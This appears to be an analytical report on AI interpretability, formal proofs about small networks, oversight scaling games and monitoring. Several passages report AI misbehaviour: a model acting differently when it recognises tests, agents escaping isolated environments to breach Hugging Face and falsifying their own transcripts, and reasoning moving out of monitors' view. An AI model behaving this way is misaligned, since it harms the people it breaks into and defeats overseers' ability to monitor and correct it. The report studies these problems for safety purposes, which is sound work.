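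In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent checkers are worth the effort, and knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But a search after the Collatz incident found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them under heavy human supervision, and proved that it can't accept a contradiction as long as the underlying set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so people still have to trust some program. But that program is far smaller than a language model, and several independently written kernels can check the same proof.

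### The largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves statements of the form "this network is right on at least a fraction *b* of its inputs" for tiny transformers with one layer and one attention head. Each network receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on all of them and calculate its exact accuracy. This is a valid proof, but it requires no understanding of how the network works and becomes impossible for larger networks.

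A shorter proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. The other is that calculation, carried out on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

To find such a calculation, they first worked out what the networks do. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so in the input (40, 40, 41, 40), the 41 receives about 3.4 / (3.4 + 3) = 53 percent of the attention.

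This explanation lets the proof skip most inputs. Suppose the input is (10, 20, 40, 30). The proof keeps the largest number and the last one, where the network gives its answer, and allows at most one other number, as in (10, 10, 40, 30) and (20, 20, 40, 30). If the network is right on all simpler inputs of this kind, a mathematical property of attention guarantees it is right on the original. There are only 87,360 combinations of largest, last and third number, with a few cases to check for each.

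An even shorter proof considers two numbers at a time. Because the network gives sufficiently small numbers so little attention, the proof treats them all alike and assumes the worst case for them. The table shows averages over 151 trained networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million (2²⁵) | 95.31% |
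| Two at a time | 2 million (2²¹) | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without a correction explained below | 2 million (2²¹) | 34.9% |

The three-number proof is about four million times shorter than running every input. Its guarantee is weaker because it counts an input as wrong whenever the network fails on any of the simpler versions. The networks get about 13,000 inputs wrong on average, but this proof can show only that they get no more than about 790,000 wrong.

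The guarantee also measures how good the explanation is. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues generally got better guarantees for networks that fitted their explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which a program takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. This suits explanations from AI models we don't trust, because a false explanation can only lead to a weak guarantee or none at all, not a false one.

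Such proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations that pass similar experiments. Researchers had proposed two different algorithms to explain how small networks learn to combine the elements of a group, a mathematical structure that describes symmetry. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned both explanations and a new one into proofs, and the new explanation gave shorter proofs of stronger guarantees. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a layer of neurons that earlier explanations of networks for clock-style addition had not covered.

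### Small errors that add up

A proof has to allow for the worst case of whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network's margin of safety is the sum of two parts, −*y* and +*y*, where *y* can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0. But a proof that finds the minimum of each part separately allows *y* to be 10 in the first part and 0 in the second. The minimums are then −10 and 0, so the proof shows only that the sum is at least −10.

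If the explanation includes the fact that both parts depend on *y*, the proof can combine them before taking the minimum. Gross and colleagues used a correction of this kind to raise the guarantee in the table from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation.

Random-looking errors are harder to handle in a proof because there may be no pattern in them to find. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 in size, but if they all have the same sign, it is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that the errors cancel.

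This happened even in the one-layer networks. The product of four matrices determines most of the attention, and it is very close to a simple pattern. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

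More layers make the problem worse. If ε is the error bound after one layer, the bound after the next is

*K*ε + δ

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and δ is the new error it adds. With *K* = 2, an error of 0.001 grows to more than 1,000 after 20 layers, even if no layer adds any new error.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this formula in a method that could derive proofs automatically from a crosscoder, so that people would not have to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of several layers with one set of features. On small language models, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers of neurons but not for a whole model. Part of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised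 the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, so better explainers could reduce the error further.

A narrower claim is easier to prove. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give the same input to a proposed circuit and the full network. A verification program then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount within a small region of inputs, such as all slight changes to one image. A successful proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in that region, whereas circuits found by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. But the experiments used standard small vision models, and the guarantees apply only near chosen inputs.

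### Estimates that can be revised

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on heuristic arguments, which estimate a network's behaviour from its structure and meet a weaker standard than proof. Researchers using such an argument can presume that two quantities are independent until somebody points out a connection, and then revise the estimate. They can therefore let errors with no known connection cancel out, whereas in a proof they would have to assume that the errors add up.

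Take a neuron that computes 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each input follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If the inputs are independent, the sum has variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. Treating it as normal too, the neuron's average output is

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

Now suppose we learn that the inputs have a correlation of 0.5. The variance rises to 25 + 2 × 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 37, and the estimate rises to √37 / √(2π) ≈ 2.43. Neither estimate required running the neuron on any inputs.

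Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do a similar calculation layer by layer in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, adding terms for how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. They tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. For the same amount of computation, it beat the usual method of averaging over random inputs, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer, which matters for safety because random prompts seldom reveal rare misbehaviour.

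ARC's approach also differs from sampling in what can be inferred from good behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by an ARC researcher, uses the example of whether whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even or odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose that 520 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1. Sampling estimates the overall average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. ARC presumes that the unchecked numbers average 0, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Similarly, ARC would not infer from a model's good behaviour on tested prompts that it behaves well on untested ones. That conclusion would have to come from an analysis of the model's weights.

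But Wu and colleagues' networks had random weights. Training adds structure, and the estimator would need "advice" about that structure to stay accurate. ARC admits in its post that its researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. It may also be impossible to recover the structure from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record structure as it appears.

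Heuristic arguments also require more trust in the explainer than proofs do. An explainer can make a model look safer than it is by mentioning only the connections that lower the estimated risk, even if everything it mentions is true. A proof can also leave things out, but it has to assume the worst about them. If the explainer is untrusted, someone else, such as another AI, would have to look for the missing connections in a heuristic argument. People could then check each connection it found.

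### When proofs become cheap

Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the agents' version is 43.1 million lines long. Writing it exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record.

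Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI-written proofs can be wordy. Hales mentions one that pruning cut from 500,000 lines to 200,000. Still, labour is much less of a constraint than it was. Gross and colleagues designed 102 proof strategies by hand to explore one toy task, and agents could now try far more.

AI can also prove properties of software. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that rewrote a widely used compression library in Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. But people write programs like this one in parts with understandable purposes, and those parts suggest how a proof should go. A trained network doesn't come divided into such parts, so a proof about it has no similar outline to follow.

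The mathematical projects also had existing proofs to follow. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows a simplified form of the one Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Nobody has written even an informal proof that a large language model is safe. AI systems can also produce new mathematics, including recent work on the Riemann hypothesis. They might therefore find arguments that people have missed, but they can't find a short proof if none exists.

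Without a shortcut, a proof would be impossibly long, because it would have to check every prompt separately, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A shortcut doesn't help if it weakens the guarantee too much. A proof that a model behaves well on 95 percent of prompts doesn't rule out a hidden goal that affects one prompt in a million. Ruling it out would require a bound above 99.9999 percent, far higher than the shorter proofs achieved for a network that picks the largest of four numbers.

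The checkers have limits too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, reports that checking the Fermat proof required a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura reports proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines, which the additional kernels can't yet handle. Better software may solve that problem, but it won't make errors cancel in a network whose structure nobody understands.

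### What should the proof say?

A correct proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to a casual reader: *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A kernel will reject any proof of it, but it can't detect that a true statement differs from the one people meant.

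Checking the statement can take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. OpenAI released 290 mathematical papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did this, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it.

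A formal proof may also fail to support the prose beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. If they are right, the formal proof can still be valid, but Lean's check of it doesn't verify the written argument. An AI explainer could likewise attach a valid proof of a network's accuracy to a false explanation of how the network works, and readers might take the proof as support for the explanation.

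In mathematics, people have a precise statement to prove, and some claims about AI models can be stated just as precisely. The task of picking the largest of four numbers has an exact definition, and so does the claim "this model never outputs this password". Researchers could also state that adding the sentence "nobody is watching" to a prompt changes the probability of each possible answer by no more than a fixed amount. A proof would be valuable, but it wouldn't cover cases where the model infers from something else that nobody is watching. Covering all of those cases would require a formal definition of what the model believes.

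The claim "the model wants what we intend" is much further from having a formal definition. The ARC post says its plan needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. It suggests an AI could defer to the user's later judgement on hard questions. But the definition must then distinguish making the world better from persuading the user that it is better. The post calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds a similar gap in interpretability research generally, which provides tools for verification and control but doesn't specify what people want.

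The first obstacle depends on the claim. The claim about the password is easy to state, but the length of its proof is a problem. Abundant AI labour may help by searching for structure that makes a short proof possible. For a claim about a model's intentions, nobody can yet write down what a proof should prove. AI can propose definitions and look for cases in which they give the wrong answer. But if people can't judge whether a definition captures what they mean, they have to trust the AI that wrote it, even if the kernel has checked the proof.

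## Does AI interpretation keep pace with growing models?

AI explainers have to produce new explanations for every new model, whether people check those explanations by experiment or by proof. To keep pace as the subject models get stronger, they have to produce enough accurate explanations before a company decides whether to release a model, and those explanations have to cover the behaviour that the decision depends on. AI has made it practical to label the parts of a large model, but explaining how every part interacts with every other remains infeasible. Explainers are also improving fastest on problems with a measurable answer, while the newest models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

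### What labels and connections cost

Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $680 for fuzzing 100,000 features covers only the scoring of labels. At that rate, scoring labels for 16 million features would cost about $109,000. To estimate the cost of writing them, suppose the explainer uses 5,000 tokens per feature, mostly to read examples, and that a million tokens cost $1:

16,000,000 features × 5,000 tokens = 80 billion tokens, or $80,000

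An agent that runs experiments on each feature would use far more tokens. At 200,000 tokens per feature, using a better model at $5 per million tokens, the cost would rise to $16 million, which a large AI company could still pay. If a new model has twice as many features, labelling them costs twice as much.

The number of possible interactions between features grows much faster, roughly quadrupling each time the number of features doubles. Sixteen million features form about 128 trillion pairs, and at the original half a cent each, explaining them all would cost $640 billion. The price of tokens would have to fall by a factor of 8 million before explaining all the pairs cost as little as labeling the features does now.

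Most pairs probably don't matter. If each feature has only 100 outgoing connections worth explaining, the total is 1.6 billion connections, and the cost falls to $8 million. But somebody has to find those connections first, and doing so took Turner and colleagues hundreds of millions of tokens of text even for a one-layer model.

Recent work on neurons gives some reason to think that few connections are useful. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are sparse, and that agents can write short descriptions that predict how they fire. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) highlights one of its results: removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. If only 8 percent of neurons matter on a given token, then at most about 0.6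 percent of the pairs (0.08²) can matter there. That is still about 800 billion of the 128 trillion pairs, and other pairs will matter on other tokens.

### When the subject is stronger than the overseer

Explanations also have to stay accurate when the subject model is stronger than the model checking it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) used four games to measure how well oversight works in that situation. In each game, a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini". Many language models played both roles against one another.

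They gave every model two Elo ratings, as in chess, one for each role. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one time in 11. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general capability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays perfectly. Ratings in a simple counting game followed this pattern.

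The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. With that gap, people would prefer the Houdini's answers about 10 times out of 11.

| Game | What the Guard does | Who gains more from capability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Votes with other villagers to expose a secret killer | Guard | 13.5% |
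| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four estimates assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which each model that passes oversight becomes the Guard for a stronger one, as in the chain of explainers. In every game, the chance of success generally falls as the gap widens.

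Extra steps help only in a game where a Guard has an advantage over an equally capable Houdini. The following example uses invented ratings. The final Houdini is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and both roles gain one rating point for each point of capability. The middle column shows a game where the Guard's advantage is 400 points, and the last column shows a game where neither role has an advantage.

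| Steps | Guard has the advantage | Even game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

When the checker has a 400-point advantage, four smaller steps are more likely to succeed than one large step, because the checker is much more likely to win each one. By eight steps, the extra chances of failure outweigh that gain. When neither side has an advantage, every added step makes the chain less likely to succeed. Shortening the steps therefore helps only if checking is already easier than hiding.

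Backdoor Code is the closest of the games to interpretation, since the Guard inspects a program for behaviour that its tests don't reveal. It is also the game in which the Houdini gains more from capability, but this is because more of the stronger Houdinis' backdoors worked at all. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard. So the game provides little evidence that stronger models are better at hiding behaviour.

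The success rates are not forecasts of how well interpretation will work. Interpretation could be easier because the Guards saw only text or code, whereas an explainer can also change the subject's activations and observe the effects. Every Houdini was also prompted to try to win, while a real subject model may have nothing to hide. But interpretation could be harder because people could often spot the backdoors easily, and a trained network is much harder to read than a short Python program. The models also dated from early 2025 or before. The finding that success depends on which side has the advantage is more likely to carry over than the percentages are.

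### Measurable failures and research judgement

AI systems now do well at safety research when an experiment can score the result. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, which is close to the problem a chain poses. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used agents at Anthropic to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

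Judging which research is worth doing is harder for AI models. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research and experienced researchers scored them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the final test kept only 92 pairs of proposals on which they were confident and mostly agreed. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, they scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

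With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score 60 percent or more about one time in 25, so some of the difference between Fable 5 and the newer models could be luck. The scores also measure agreement with people, and a model could be right when it disagrees with them. But Baig and colleagues chose human judgement as the standard because this kind of research has no better one, and by that standard the newer models show no improvement.

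The distinction between solving a problem and choosing one also appears outside safety research. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models that had access to research literature only up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the general directions of that research but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test undervalues original proposals, because a good idea that nobody published in 2026 would get no credit.

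Models may be improving quickly at designing experiments, a skill that the agents studying circuits often lacked. In Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), a model plans experiments on a fixed research problem and interprets the results, while a second agent writes the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the computing power (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, frontier models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by final scores, the advantage has doubled only about every 15 months, and its growth has not sped up. The test has only eight tasks, drawn from AI development in general rather than interpretability.

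If these results carry over to interpretation, stronger explainers should get better at finding out what a given neuron does or what caused a given mistake, because experiments can settle both questions. They may improve more slowly at deciding which of a model's millions of features deserve attention. Without that skill, an explainer could accurately explain many things that don't matter.

### Two teams lower their aims

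Leading human researchers have stopped trying to explain everything. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Robert Wiblin had earlier written, in his introduction to an interview with Nanda, that Nanda saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

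The team's reasoning was partly about tools. SAEs still reconstructed activations with large errors, and the team saw no sign that the errors would go away. Backup components made intervention results hard to interpret. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs on measures such as reconstruction error, but later concluded that it had learned far more by trying them on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

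The other part was about the models, which had become harder to explain partly because of how people use them. An agent may take many steps, call outside tools and act on the results, and it chooses each word with some randomness. Explaining how a network predicts one token covers only a small part of that behavior. So more skilled explainers face a larger job even when the network hasn't grown.

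Nanda and colleagues don't rule out an eventual complete account, and they count agents' new ability to carry out some investigations among the field's successes. But they think researchers can do useful work with very incomplete knowledge, and give an example from an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in the model, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Using a single pair of prompts, researchers found a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent, and SAEs, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

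The post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability methods by whether they beat simpler methods at a task, they will keep the methods that perform best and neglect work that improves understanding. This matters for the bootstrapping argument because a direction that changes one model's behaviour doesn't explain that behaviour, and may give little help with the next model.

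Anthropic's team came to a similar position a year later. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is turning out to be tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Explanations in time for a decision

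Some interpretation is finished before a model's release. The audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 both produced findings before Anthropic released the models, but only on particular questions. Neither model has yet been fully explained, and stronger models now exist.

Reading neurons directly could shorten the delay before researchers can interpret a new model, because they don't have to train an SAE or collect labelled examples first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons using descriptions and examples of what makes them fire. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

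A check that runs on the subject model itself can keep pace automatically. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude judge the safety of each conversation just after it responds. This takes little extra compute, since the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the most serious ones. The assessments improve as the models do. But this method is meant to detect misuse by users, and it uses the conversation rather than the activations. It would be a poor way to find out whether Claude was hiding something, because it relies on Claude's own report.

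Interpreters also have less time because models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. A monitor can read this reasoning without any knowledge of the network, but as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, more of their behaviour can be explained only through interpretability. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

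### What goes unread

Even a good translator of activations covers only a small part of what a model does. In the audit of Opus 4.6, for example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at only 50 random tokens per transcript. If an agent's transcript is 100,000 tokens long and a plan to deceive someone is visible in the activations at 100 of them, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of those 100 about 5 percent of the time.

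Describing every token, at 500 tokens per description, would take 50 million tokens, or $50 at the price assumed earlier. An investigator could pay that for one suspicious transcript, but a company with a million such transcripts a day would need $50 million a day. The descriptions would still cover only one layer, and nobody could read them all, so another model would have to search them for anything alarming.

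Interpretability tools may go unused in the case where they matter most. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) compared the published investigations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Neither their 91-page report nor OpenAI's own 51-page report contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

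The absence of these words doesn't prove that nobody examined the model's internals. But METR wrote that it couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either. The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because the agents had researched how to edit or delete them, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of those it evaluated. Henry thinks reading a model's activations would be harder to defeat in this way, but accepts that the available tools are immature and work poorly on long tasks like this one.

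A simpler safeguard than a more capable explainer might have been enough. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running at the time.

Descriptions of neurons and features are also incomplete, because they depend on the texts researchers use to produce them. testingthewaters praises the recent results on neurons but points out that the field's original purpose was to anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. It is also unclear how far the results apply to the leading companies' models, whose designs aren't public.

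### Models designed to be interpreted

Developers could also make the models easier to explain instead of relying on better explainers. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues saw some progress in this direction but no sign that it would become cheap enough for frontier models. The most substantial evidence against that view came eight months later from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that learned to represent labelled concepts while learning to generate text.

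Guide Labs first extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained a model to label text with these concepts. That system annotated over a trillion tokens, which no team of people could have done. Guide Labs used AI here to prepare the training data rather than to explain the finished model.

The researchers then inserted a layer of concepts just before the model's output. The score of every possible next token is an exact sum:

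score = contributions from known concepts + contributions from everything else

In an invented example, "Austin" gets 4 points from the concept "Texas", 3 from "capital cities" and 1 from everything else, for a score of 8. Removing "Texas" at that layer would lower the score to exactly 4. With an ordinary SAE, the sum of the features would only approximate the activation, and the rest of the model wouldn't depend on them.

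The researchers trained two types of language model with and without the concept layer, over a roughly 1,000-fold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly less efficient, but the loss in efficiency didn't grow with scale. Every measure of interpretability improved as the models grew. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately, kept known concepts more separate from the rest, and relied more on the known ones for their output. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

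This is the best evidence so far that models needn't get harder to understand as they grow. But the exact sum explains only the last step. It can show that "Texas" contributed to "Austin" without showing how the earlier layers got from "Dallas" to "Texas". The concepts also come from existing documents, so if a much stronger model developed a concept that no person has, that concept would appear under "everything else". And because the structure has to be part of the training, the method can't help with models that have already been trained.
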